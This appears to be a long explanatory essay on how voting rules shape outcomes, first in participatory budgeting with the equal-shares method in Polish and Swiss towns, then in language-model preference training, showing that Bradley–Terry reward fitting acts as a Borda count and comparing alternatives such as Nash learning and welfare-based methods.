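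The number of voters left with nothing is more informative than the number of winning projects, since a city can always fund more projects by choosing cheap ones. In Wieliczka, which used the method for environmental projects, 18 percent of voters got none of the projects they had voted for, compared with 28 percent under the old rule. The southern part of the municipality got projects, but would have had none under the old rule. These figures come from *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023), an analysis by a team that included the method's designers. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), a group with many of the same members, also found considerably fairer results when they recounted other cities' ballots using the method.

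Half of Wieliczka's voters chose only one project, and each voter's virtual share had to rise from about 151 złoty to 313 to use up the budget. One project costing 50,000 złoty lost because its supporters had only 49,998 left. The way the shares were raised partly explains this narrow margin. One more złoty per voter would probably have covered the gap, but the city had less than 5,000 real złoty left and could not have paid for the project, so the shares stopped rising just before it could win.

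Another project, a nature trail, lost because 43 percent of its supporters had also voted for a more popular project, which used up 40,000 złoty of their shares. Equal shares is not strategyproof, because some of these voters could have helped the trail by leaving the popular project off their ballots and trusting others to pay for it.

Świecie learned from Wieliczka and required people to vote for at least three projects. It also excluded any project whose share of voters was less than a third of its share of the budget. This rule removed a project that would have taken 48 percent of the money but had votes from under 15 percent of voters.

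In Aarau, each voter distributed ten points among at least three projects. The best-known losing project, a "wild bees' paradise", was the third most popular, with support from a third of voters, but would have taken 40 percent of the budget. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, the winning projects came from every district, whereas the old rule would have funded only projects for the centre or the whole city.

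The gains in voter satisfaction may depend on how one measures it. Voters in Wieliczka got an average of 1.61 of the projects they chose, up from 1.47. Equal shares produced fairer results in Amsterdam's data, but slightly lower average satisfaction. The Wieliczka figure counts every project equally. The Amsterdam analysis measured satisfaction by the money spent on projects a voter approved, which favours expensive, popular projects.

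### What voters thought

Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, surveyed people in Aarau before and after the vote. Among the 252 voters who answered both surveys, support for equal shares over the old rule rose from 54 to 80 percent, and the share who found it fairer rose from 45 to 89 percent. Most of the change came from seeing the results each rule produced, and explaining the method added only about five percentage points.

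These figures probably overstate the method's popularity. The researchers had helped design the process, and people who complete two surveys are likely to be more interested than most. The questions also differed slightly, since the first survey asked about an invented example and the second about the real results. In the second survey, only 53 percent said they understood how equal shares picks the winners, and 41 percent thought it fair that popular projects can struggle to get funding.

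Experiments elsewhere give mixed results. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), participants who did well under the old rule tended to call its result fair, but under equal shares there was no significant link between doing well and calling the result fair. *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?* (Rosenfeld and Talmon, 2021) gave 215 people simple budget problems and found that some modern rules differed greatly from what participants expected, while more standard rules came closer.

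### Why cities could adopt it

As with Boston's school assignment, no politician's seat depended on the rule. Aarau had also never held a participatory budget before, so there were no past winners who wanted to keep an older rule. The city's final report, *Abschlussbericht zur Stadtidee 2023*, describes a pilot supported by a national research programme, and the academics also supplied voting software. Wieliczka tried the method on only part of its participatory budget. Voters didn't have to learn a new kind of ballot, since equal shares works with ordinary approval votes.

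The method has spread slowly since then. The University of Warsaw (2025) names Winterthur in Switzerland and Assen in the Netherlands as later users. It also reports that the council of Pruszków, near Warsaw, had adopted the method for a budget of about 2.2 million złoty, the largest so far. Poland's biggest cities had not adopted it. In 2025, a Swiss arts committee used a variant to combine voting with discussion. According to *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), the committee's 38 residents had equal budgets as individuals and further budgets as members of groups that judged the proposals' public value. They divided 378,901 francs among 43 of 121 proposals.

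### Who proposes, and who acts on the result

A fair voting rule can't make up for a poor list of projects. Aarau's residents proposed 161 ideas, and organisers dropped some and merged others, leaving 33 on the ballot. The voting rule also seems to influence what people propose. The average project in Aarau asked for about 14 percent of the budget, roughly half the usual figure in earlier participatory budgets elsewhere, perhaps because the city had told people that cheaper projects would need fewer votes.

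Organised groups have an advantage at both stages. In the 2026 Polish opinion article *Budżet obywatelski wymaga pilnej korekty*, Lebel complains that schools, parishes and sports clubs mobilise their members and win money for facilities that other residents can't always use. In Kraków, which doesn't use equal shares, a series of football projects took almost 10 million złoty in 2025. The city then tightened its rules on public access. An activist quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Budżet obywatelski nie powinien być tylko corocznym konkursem popularności* said the dispute had discouraged many people from proposing anything.

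Equal shares would limit such a group's control of the budget to roughly its share of the voters, so a club whose members cast 5 percent of the ballots would control about 5 percent of the money. But the method divides the budget only among those who vote, so any group that brings out more of its members gets a larger share. In Aarau, about 6 percent of residents (1,330 people) voted, along with some outsiders with a connection to the city.

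Winning the vote doesn't guarantee that a project will happen either. By the end of 2024, Aarau had completed nine of its 17 winning projects and extended the deadline for five. The other three had failed, mainly because they proved impractical or too expensive.

A citizens' panel usually has even less control over what happens next, because it only gives advice. Officials also choose its question and can ignore its advice. But Flanigan and colleagues credit two assemblies commissioned by Ireland's parliament with leading to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion, although parliament had to agree to hold referendums and voters made the final decision. Since 2019, two Belgian regional parliaments have set up permanent bodies of randomly chosen citizens, so these panels no longer depend on a government deciding each time to create one.

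## The voting rule inside preference training of language models

Cities that let residents divide a budget know they are choosing a voting rule. Companies that train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also combine many people's judgments, but they usually treat those judgments as imperfect measurements of which answer is really better. When people disagree because they want different things, the same calculation acts as a voting rule, and theorists have worked out which one.

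### How preference training works

Developers train a language model first on a large amount of text and then on examples of good answers. They often improve it further with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps.

1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, such as a user's question, and an annotator (a person who judges answers) picks the better one.
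2. Developers fit a *reward model*, a second program that gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices.
3. They train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that preference training relies on comparisons because people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one.

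Most developers connect scores to choices through the *Bradley–Terry model*, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $z$ is

$$\Pr(y\succ z)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(z)}}=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, a gap of 1 means 73 percent and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. Developers then look for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. If $y^+$ is the answer an annotator picked in a comparison and $y^-$ is the other one, this means minimising the loss

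$$-\sum_{(y^+,\,y^-)}\log\sigma\big(r(y^+)-r(y^-)\big).$$

Suppose 55 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.20, at which the model predicts that 55 percent will prefer A. The model treats the other 45 annotators as having made a mistake, one that is common when two answers are almost equally good. This makes sense if the annotators are judging which of two proofs is correct, but less sense if the answers take different sides on abortion. The scores are the same in both cases.

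*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an invented example of the harm this can do. A company trains an assistant for college applicants and asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If 80 percent of users come from richer families, most of the feedback favours other content, and the assistant learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

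The reward model's input includes the answers but not the annotator's income. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information *hidden context*, and it can also include the criterion the annotator used. In one dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Developers who fit one reward model to the whole dataset combine the two criteria, much as Nurmi's official combined research, teaching and outside impact.

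### Why the fit is a Borda count

In an idealised case, the fitted scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count does. This assumes that developers know what share of people prefer one answer to the other in every pair, that they compare all pairs equally often, and that each answer's score can vary independently of the others.

Let $P(y,z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$. The loss is then

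$$L(r)=-\sum_{y\neq z}P(y,z)\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

At the minimum, a small change in any one score makes no difference to the loss, so its derivative with respect to each $r(y)$ is zero. Because $P(z,y)=1-P(y,z)$, this condition simplifies to

$$\sum_{z\neq y}P(y,z)=\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

The left side is the Borda score of $y$ divided by the number of people. Adding $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$ to both sides extends the sum on the right to every answer, so the right side becomes $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\sum_z\sigma(t-r(z))$. This function is the same for all answers and always increases with $t$, so an answer with a higher Borda score also has a higher reward.

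The loss sometimes has no minimum. If everyone prefers A to B, for instance, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows. Developers can prevent this by adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$ for large scores. The penalty adds $\lambda r(y)$ to the right side, and this term also increases with the score, so the proof still works.

Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

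If L, C and R from the 100-voter election were three answers to a prompt, the fitted reward would rank them C, R, L, in line with their Borda scores of 125, 95 and 80. The fit is wrong about every pair:

| Comparison | Actual share | Share the fitted scores imply |
|---|---|---|
| C over L | 60% | about 65% |
| C over R | 65% | about 60% |
| R over L | 60% | about 55% |

The errors cancel out in each answer's average, which is all that the equation requires.

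The Borda winner here is also the Condorcet winner, but it need not be. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Red | Green | Blue |
| 3 | Blue | Red | Green |

Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so the fitted reward puts red first even though most people rank blue first.

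Halpern and colleagues observe that the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrower majority strongly supports. Someone who wants a chatbot to avoid offending people may welcome this, but critics of the Borda count complain that it rewards blandness.

### Which answers developers compare

The proof assumed that developers compare all pairs equally often. If they don't, an answer's score depends on its chance of beating the rivals that developers happen to sample. In the colour example, everyone prefers red to green, but only three of the five prefer blue to green, so red gains more than blue from comparisons with green. Red scores higher than blue if green makes up more than 20 percent of the sampled answers, and blue scores higher if green makes up less.

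Leaving out a comparison can matter even more when preferences form a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the fitted reward then depends on which pairs are in the data. In Condorcet's three-voter cycle, if the data include no comparisons of A with C, the fitted reward ranks A first and implies that 80 percent of people prefer A to C, although only a third do.

### Labels that record only the majority

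If several annotators judge each pair, developers can keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects do this and treat the minority's choices as noise.

This changes the voting rule to Copeland's method, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat head to head. Every $P(y,z)$ becomes 1 or 0, so the left side of the equation counts an answer's wins. In the colour example, blue beats both other colours and comes first.

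But training on majority labels makes a majority of 51 percent indistinguishable from one of 99 percent. It also doesn't help the students who need the Pell Grant, because it removes their choices from the data. With or without majority labels, the richer students' slight preference would outweigh the poorer students' serious need, because the comparisons don't record how much each choice mattered to the person making it.

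### Near-duplicate answers

Adding copies of L changed the Borda winner in the 100-voter election, and the same can happen in training. Suppose 55 people prefer answer A to answer B and 45 prefer B to A. A leads 55 points to 45. Developers then add B′, a slightly worse version of B that everyone ranks just below it.

| People | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
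| 55 | A, B, B′ | 110 | 55 | 0 |
| 45 | B, B′, A | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Total | | 110 | 145 | 45 |

B now leads by 145 points to 110, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The fitted scores imply that about 63 percent of people prefer B to A, but only 45 percent do. With majority labels, A would stay ahead because it still beats both versions of B.

The 55 people who prefer A could also protect it by lying. If they claimed to prefer B′ to B, A would have 110 points, B′ would have 100 and B would have 90. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences. A single annotator would rarely know enough to benefit from misreporting, but an organised group might.

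Clones are rare in elections because candidates are people and parties limit how many of them run. In preference training, a language model writes the options. Halpern and colleagues explain that for many prompts it tends to repeat a few basic answers with different wording, order or length. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but it is harder to decide when two paraphrases are the same answer. The number of versions of each answer then depends on how the developers sampled and filtered the answers, rather than on what people want.

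*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that when developers add an answer almost identical to an existing one, a training method should give the two almost the same reward and barely change the rewards of all the other answers. The standard way of fitting rewards doesn't meet this condition.

The proposed repair treats every possible answer as a point in space, with similar answers close together, and gives each answer in the data a weight. The weight is the share of the space that lies closer to that answer than to any other answer in the data, so answers in a crowded area get little weight. The method then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers and fits the scores as usual.

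In the colour example, suppose the data contain five versions of blue, four of red and one of green, and that people have no preference between versions of the same colour. Blue leads because green makes up only 10 percent of the answers. Adding two more versions of green would raise its share to 25 percent and put red ahead. Under the repair, the three versions of green share roughly the weight that one had before, so the ranking stays the same.

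The repair wouldn't restore A's lead over B, however. Its guarantee assumes that preferences change gradually as answers change, which means that people must be almost evenly split between two nearly identical answers. Everyone in the example prefers B to B′, and B still comes first if A gets half the weight and the two versions of B get a quarter each. (If people were evenly split between B and B′, A would have kept its lead without any repair, by 110 points to 95.)

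The weights also depend on how developers measure similarity. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" have opposite meanings, but a measure based on wording could treat them as copies.

### Rewards that cannot produce every ranking

The Borda result assumes that each answer can be given any score. A real reward model also has to score answers that nobody has judged, so it calculates scores from features of the text. In the simplest version, a list of numbers $\phi(y)$ describes each answer, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, $r_\theta(y)=\theta\cdot\phi(y)$, with the weights $\theta$ set during training.

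Linear rewards rule out many rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three answers whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. If the feature is length, a positive weight puts the longest answer first and a negative weight puts the shortest first. The middle answer can never come first, and four of the six possible rankings cannot occur. Yet if people's preferences about length are single-peaked, the middle answer may well be the Condorcet winner.

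Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, set this difficulty aside by assuming that each person's ranking comes from some weighted sum of the features. They proved that even if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the fitted reward may still rank them the other way round, which no standard voting rule does. It may also contradict a consistent majority ranking that some choice of weights would have produced. These results hold for the Bradley–Terry loss and the other convex losses that developers commonly use. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof but say that correcting it leaves the result intact.

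The reason is easiest to see with one annotator and a limit on the size of the weights, as in an example from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). In a numerical version of that example, the annotator cares twice as much about clarity as about detail.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Annotator's value | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | about 1.00 |
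| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | about −0.09 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the squares of the two weights must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the other answers mainly in detail. The loss is lowest when the weights rank these two pairs correctly by a wide margin, so the fitted weights are almost 1 for detail and about 0.06 for clarity. These weights rank b above c, although the only annotator prefers c to b.

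Without the limit, larger weights would get all three comparisons right. Disagreement among annotators also acts as a limit, because a large reward gap between two answers raises the training loss if many people prefer the lower-scored one. In an example from Ge and colleagues, one group values both features and the other cares only about having less of the first. With suitable group sizes, the best fit ignores the second feature, even though nobody objects to it. Both groups would prefer an answer with slightly less of the first feature and more of the second, but this answer gets a lower reward.

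Majority labels don't solve this problem. Ge and colleagues proved that with linear rewards, any rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair sometimes violates a unanimous preference. They also designed a rule that respects both unanimous preferences and consistent majorities, but it builds the ranking one place at a time instead of minimising a loss.

### What restores unanimity

Hollender and Kraiczy showed that more flexible reward models can still fail in these ways. For polynomials of any fixed degree, they constructed cases in which the fit violates both unanimity and a consistent majority ranking. For polynomials of degree two, eight answers and three annotators are enough. They proved a similar result about unanimity for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. A more flexible formula can handle any particular case, but it will still fail on some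 larger one.

Changing the data works better. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that a linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the compared answers differ in every possible direction equally often and always by the same amount. No feature then dominates the fit merely because the data contain more comparisons about it. The condition is idealised, and even when it holds, the fit can still contradict a consistent majority ranking. But the result suggests that developers could reduce violations of unanimous preferences by choosing which answers to compare.

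Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a small correction to each answer's linear reward, and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies both conditions. This always works for answers in the data, as far as majority cycles permit, but new answers have no correction. So they also offer a version that tries to make the linear reward satisfy the conditions without corrections. On a real dataset, this version violated majority or unanimous preferences 16 percent less often than the standard linear fit.

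The theorems don't show how often large reward models fail like this. Those models are far more flexible than a weighted sum, and developers usually adjust the features during training as well. Large groups of annotators are also rarely unanimous. Unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a constitution. A violation there would give the higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

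### The case that training respects majorities

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) suggest that RLHF works in practice, despite breaking so many conditions, because of how developers collect the data. Paying several people to judge the same pair is expensive, so usually only one person does. Every $P(y,z)$ in the data is then 1 or 0, just as with majority labels, and the fit becomes Copeland's method. Xiao and colleagues prove that if exactly one annotator has judged each pair, the reward model ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, and it follows the majority ranking whenever the majorities are consistent.

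The proof is sound, but each of these majorities consists of one person. Suppose L, C and R are again three answers, and developers ask a different randomly chosen voter about each pair. C is the Condorcet winner among all 100 voters, but the three labels often show something else:

| What the labels show | Chance |
|---|---|
| C beats both others | 39% |
| R beats both others | 21% |
| L beats both others | 16% |
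| A cycle | 24% |

If one randomly chosen voter ranks all three answers instead, the labels match that person's ranking. This method, called random dictatorship, gives C the lowest chance of coming first but always satisfies the theorem.

Real reward models also don't learn each pair separately. If thousands of prompts raise much the same question and a different person judges each one, the model has to fit all those judgments reasonably well with one set of scores. In effect, this pools the judgments, and the shares of 60 or 65 percent reappear. So even if each pair in the dataset has only one annotator, the fitted model may still behave much more like a Borda count.

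Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of current practice "largely incidental". They warn developers who collect several judgments per pair against fitting these directly, and recommend first reducing each pair's judgments to a majority label.

Another, simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that annotators largely agree on many tasks, such as following instructions or summarising a text, and almost any rule gives good results in those cases. The choice of rule matters on questions where annotators disagree.

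Majority cycles are another reason to doubt that following majorities is enough. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that even with three annotators, a cycle somewhere among the answers becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) concludes from the same work that training on a single reward is statistically fragile. But a cycle among poor answers does little harm if one good answer beats them all, and voters' preferences in real elections can contain far fewer cycles than models of random preferences predict.

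### Two differences from an election

An election chooses among the candidates on the ballot, whereas a reward model has to generalise from a few judgments to answers, prompts and people missing from the data. A rule can therefore treat every comparison in the data properly and still score a new answer badly. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) describes the differences between the two settings and restates the usual axioms for preference training. Even a perfect voting rule would only determine how to combine the judgments developers have, and they would still need to estimate the missing ones.

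The other difference is that users never see the ranking. They see what the language model writes after training, so the final model is what people should judge. In theory, the last step of RLHF changes the chance of each answer from $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ to

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\beta$ is larger when the penalty for moving away from the original model is smaller.

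Suppose the original model is equally likely to give either of the two answers that divide people 55 to 45. With $\beta=1$, the trained model gives A 55 percent of the time, the same as A's share of support. It gives A 88 percent of the time with $\beta=10$ and 98 percent with $\beta=20$. The reward model is the same in all three cases, but the minority's answer almost disappears at $\beta=20$.

Penalizing the model for moving away from the original model limits this effect, but *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that the Borda count still fails important axioms when training includes such a penalty.

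Training can also magnify the effect of clones. Suppose developers add B′, a copy of B, to the data, and the original model gives A half the time and each version of B a quarter of the time. With $\beta=10$, the trained model would give A 88 percent of the time without the copy, but with it the model gives B about 99 percent of the time.

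## Other ways to combine conflicting feedback

Standard preference training gives every answer one score and then trains the language model to produce the highest-scoring answers. People with minority views can lose out at either step. Some proposed replacements drop the scores and compare answers directly. Others give each group a share of the answers, maximise a stated measure of welfare, or train for each user separately. It is unclear how widely these methods are used outside research. Halpern and colleagues survey most of them and name no deployed model whose developers used one, but a company could use one without announcing it.

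### Nash learning

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Google DeepMind introduced, has no reward model. Developers instead train a network to estimate what share of people prefer one answer to another. They then treat training as a game between two language models. Both answer the same prompt, and each tries to write the answer that people are more likely to prefer. The aim is a model that no other model beats on average. If $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that people prefer an answer from model $\pi$ to one from model $\pi'$, the solution is

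$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

In practice, developers approximate this solution by training the model against versions of itself, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Without the penalty, a model should always give the Condorcet winner if there is one. If there is a majority cycle, it has to randomize among answers. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, and the model gives the answers with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$.

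- An opponent that always answers A wins against B and loses to C by equal margins, so it comes out ahead unless $p_B\le p_C$.
- An opponent that always answers B comes out ahead unless $p_C\le p_A$.
- An opponent that always answers C comes out ahead unless $p_A\le p_B$.

All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the model gives each answer a third of the time.

This solution is a *maximal lottery*, a random choice that no other option or lottery beats in expected majority margin. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea for voting, and Peter Fishburn developed it. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In Nurmi's 14-voter cycle, A beats B by 8 votes, B beats C by 4 and C beats A by 2, so the lottery picks A with probability 4/14, B with 2/14 and C with 8/14. C gets the highest probability because the only option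 that beats it, B, loses badly to A.

Maximal lotteries also handle clones better than the Borda count. In the earlier example with a slightly worse copy of B, Nash learning still chooses A, which beats both versions of B. But Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a near-copy can change the lottery, no matter how similar the two answers are.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, accepted by the Annals of Statistics, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward can represent majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. They also prove that, without ties or a penalty, Nash learning mixes answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that the mix then includes at least three answers.

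If annotators' rankings are random, a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of answers grows. With $n$ answers and $m\ge3$ annotators, the chance of one shrinks roughly like

$$n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil}.$$

For three annotators this is $1/\sqrt n$, so with a hundred times as many answers, a Condorcet winner is about a tenth as likely. The result holds even if some rankings are considerably more likely than others.

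Liu and colleagues conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences, which seems too optimistic. They calculate their probabilities from random rankings, which produce cycles more often than real elections do. Mixing answers because of a cycle also doesn't ensure that minorities get a fair share. If 55 people prefer A and 45 prefer B, there is no cycle, and the model always gives A.

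### How much welfare a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how well these methods serve users on average. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, taking the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 5 means that average utility may be as low as a fifth of what was achievable.

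In their model, each answer $y$ has a utility $u(y)$ between 0 and 1 for each person, and the person prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y)-u(z)))$. When $\beta$ is higher, people more often choose the answer with the higher utility for them.

In the Pell Grant example with $\beta=10$, advice about the grant is worth 1 to the poorest 20 percent of users and nothing to the rest, while other advice is worth 0.1 to the richer 80 percent and nothing to the poorer users. Average utility is 0.2 with the grant advice and 0.08 with the other advice. But richer users pick the other advice 73 percent of the time and poorer users almost never do, so the other advice wins about 58 percent of comparisons. Without a penalty, RLHF and Nash learning both select it, and users get two-fifths of the achievable welfare.

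The loss can be larger. If 1 percent of users gain 1 unit of utility from one answer and the other 99 percent gain 0.0021 units from another, the second answer wins slightly more than half the comparisons, even though the first would give users almost five times as much utility on average.

When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

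which is about 5 when $\beta=10$. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves this limit and RLHF does not.

| Method | Distortion if the model can change freely | Distortion if it must stay near the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF | At least about $\beta$, and at most a multiple of $\beta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or have no limit |

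(The approximations are for large $\beta$. RLHF's distortion has no limit under some ways of choosing which pairs people compare.)

The guarantees get worse when people choose more reliably, because inconsistent choices carry information about strength of preference. Someone who barely prefers A will often pick B, while someone who strongly prefers A almost never will. If everyone always picked the answer they preferred, these two people's choices would be identical.

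These results assume unlimited data and treat each prompt separately, so they don't account for the difficulty of generalising to new prompts. They also assume that a utility of 0.5 means the same for one person as for another, an interpersonal comparison of the kind Arrow rejected. Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than RLHF, but it does just as badly in the Pell Grant example.

Gölz and colleagues point out that the results for RLHF also apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits one Bradley–Terry score per chatbot to votes from users with different tastes. Some groups can still do badly when the average is good. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines this problem.

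### Giving groups their share

A small shift in opinion can reverse the answer given by a model trained by RLHF or Nash learning without a penalty. If 100 people split 55 to 45 in favor of A over B, and six of A's supporters change their minds, the model goes from always giving A to always giving B.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a group's influence should depend on its size instead. It groups people by their favourite answer. If a share $w_k$ of people like answer $k$ best, the model should give that answer with probability at least $\alpha w_k$, with $\alpha$ as close to 1 as possible. Random dictatorship achieves $\alpha=1$, but it requires knowing everyone's favourite, and the usual training data record only the share of people who prefer one answer to another.

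Those shares don't always show how many people rank each option first. The head-to-head results of the 100-voter election would be the same if 60 people ranked C, R, L, 35 ranked L, R, C and 5 ranked L, C, R. C would then have 60 first-place rankings instead of 25, and R would have none instead of 35.

The data do, however, limit how many people can like each answer best. Anyone who likes an answer best also prefers it to each rival, so the share of people who like it best can't exceed its lowest head-to-head share. The limits are 40 percent for L, 60 percent for C and 35 percent for R. One simple rule makes each answer's probability proportional to its limit, which gives L about 30 percent, C 44 percent and R 26 percent. Every group then gets at least 74 percent of its proportional share, whichever set of rankings is true.

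Kim and colleagues build their method on this kind of inference and add a setting that moves the model towards the Condorcet winner. They report that it was effective on recommendation tasks and language models and could handle problems of that size.

In the 100-voter election, the simple proportional rule chooses L almost a third of the time, even though most voters rank it last. The rule also counts only first choices, so a compromise that everybody ranks second gets no guaranteed share. Proportionality makes more sense for opinions and tastes than for facts or safety. If 5 percent of annotators favour a false answer, few people would want a chatbot to give it to one user in twenty.

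Another approach is to train several reward models together, so that the share of models scoring one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer it. If 55 percent of people prefer A to B, 11 of 20 reward models should score A higher. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to use these models. A chatbot could show several answers side by side, look for a statement that different groups can accept, or follow the reward model that best matches what a user says they want. It could also pick a reward model at random, but then two people asking the same question might get opposite answers.

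### Maximising a chosen measure of welfare

Developers could instead decide what they mean by a good result for everyone and train for that directly. To do this, they need to know how much the answers matter to people. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. If each annotator compares the two answers once, the vote splits evenly, as it might if nobody cared which answer they got.

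Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, asking each annotator for two comparisons is enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is. Developers could then use any measure of welfare they liked. How long people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from estimates of each person's preferences and ask how to combine them. They consider questions with two options. For question $z$, the list $\alpha_z$ describes how the options differ, and $\theta_n$ contains the weights person $n$ gives to those differences. Person $n$ therefore gains $\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n$ if the model picks the first option instead of the second. If the model picks the first with probability $q_z$, the person's average gain compared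 with a coin flip is

$$U_n=\mathbb E_z\big[(q_z-\tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n\big]=\theta_n\cdot\psi,\qquad \psi=\mathbb E_z\big[(q_z-\tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\big].$$

The list $\psi$, called the model's *impact*, is the same for everyone. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of its entries, and so is total welfare. Developers can therefore find the best impact by linear programming, a standard way to maximise a weighted sum within fixed limits, and then look for a model that produces it.

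They can also limit how much anyone loses. Suppose a model often faces two questions that affect Lena and Omar:

| Question | Lena's gain if the model picks the first option | Omar's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 |

Total welfare is highest if the model always picks the first option. Compared with coin flips, Lena then gains 4.5 over the two questions and Omar loses 2, for a total gain of 2.5. If nobody may do worse than under coin flips, the best model picks the first option on question 1 and the second on question 2. Lena then gains 1.5 and Omar breaks even, so the total gain falls to 1.5. In general, a limit like this has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects.

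Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to four sets of real choices: who should get a kidney, which organisations should receive donated food, which answers from language models are better, and whom to save in trolley problems. The data on model answers came from 2,387 annotators, some of whom would have been worse off than under random choice, whether developers maximised total welfare, used RLHF or let a random person decide. Limits on harm prevented this but lowered average welfare. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people.

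The method infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, so a decisive annotator counts for more than a hesitant one with the same priorities. This comparison is debatable, because a hesitant person may care just as much but find the questions hard.

### Annotators who misreport

Adding up reported gains also rewards exaggeration. If there were no limit on harm and Omar claimed he would lose 7 on question 1, the reported total would fall to −1 and the model would pick the option he wants.

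Wojtowicz and colleagues describe rules that prevent this, provided preferences fit their linear model. Under one rule, people report only which option they prefer on each question, and the majority decides. Omar gains nothing by exaggerating, because his vote counts the same however much he claims to lose. Random dictatorship is also strategyproof. A single model can match or closely approximate its average effects by picking each option about as often as people prefer it.

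Ordinary RLHF can have the same effect under strict conditions. Annotators must always pick the option they prefer, the training questions must match those the model gets in use, and the model must keep its fitted probabilities. If developers push the model towards the highest score, as they usually do, it no longer keeps those probabilities, and annotators can again benefit from lying.

A strategyproof rule can fall far short of the highest possible total welfare, because it can't use people's reports of how strong their preferences are. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated this shortfall for random dictatorship. They also checked how often the preferences they fitted predicted choices they had left out of the fitting.

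| Decision | Welfare lost | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Model answers | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 79.5% |
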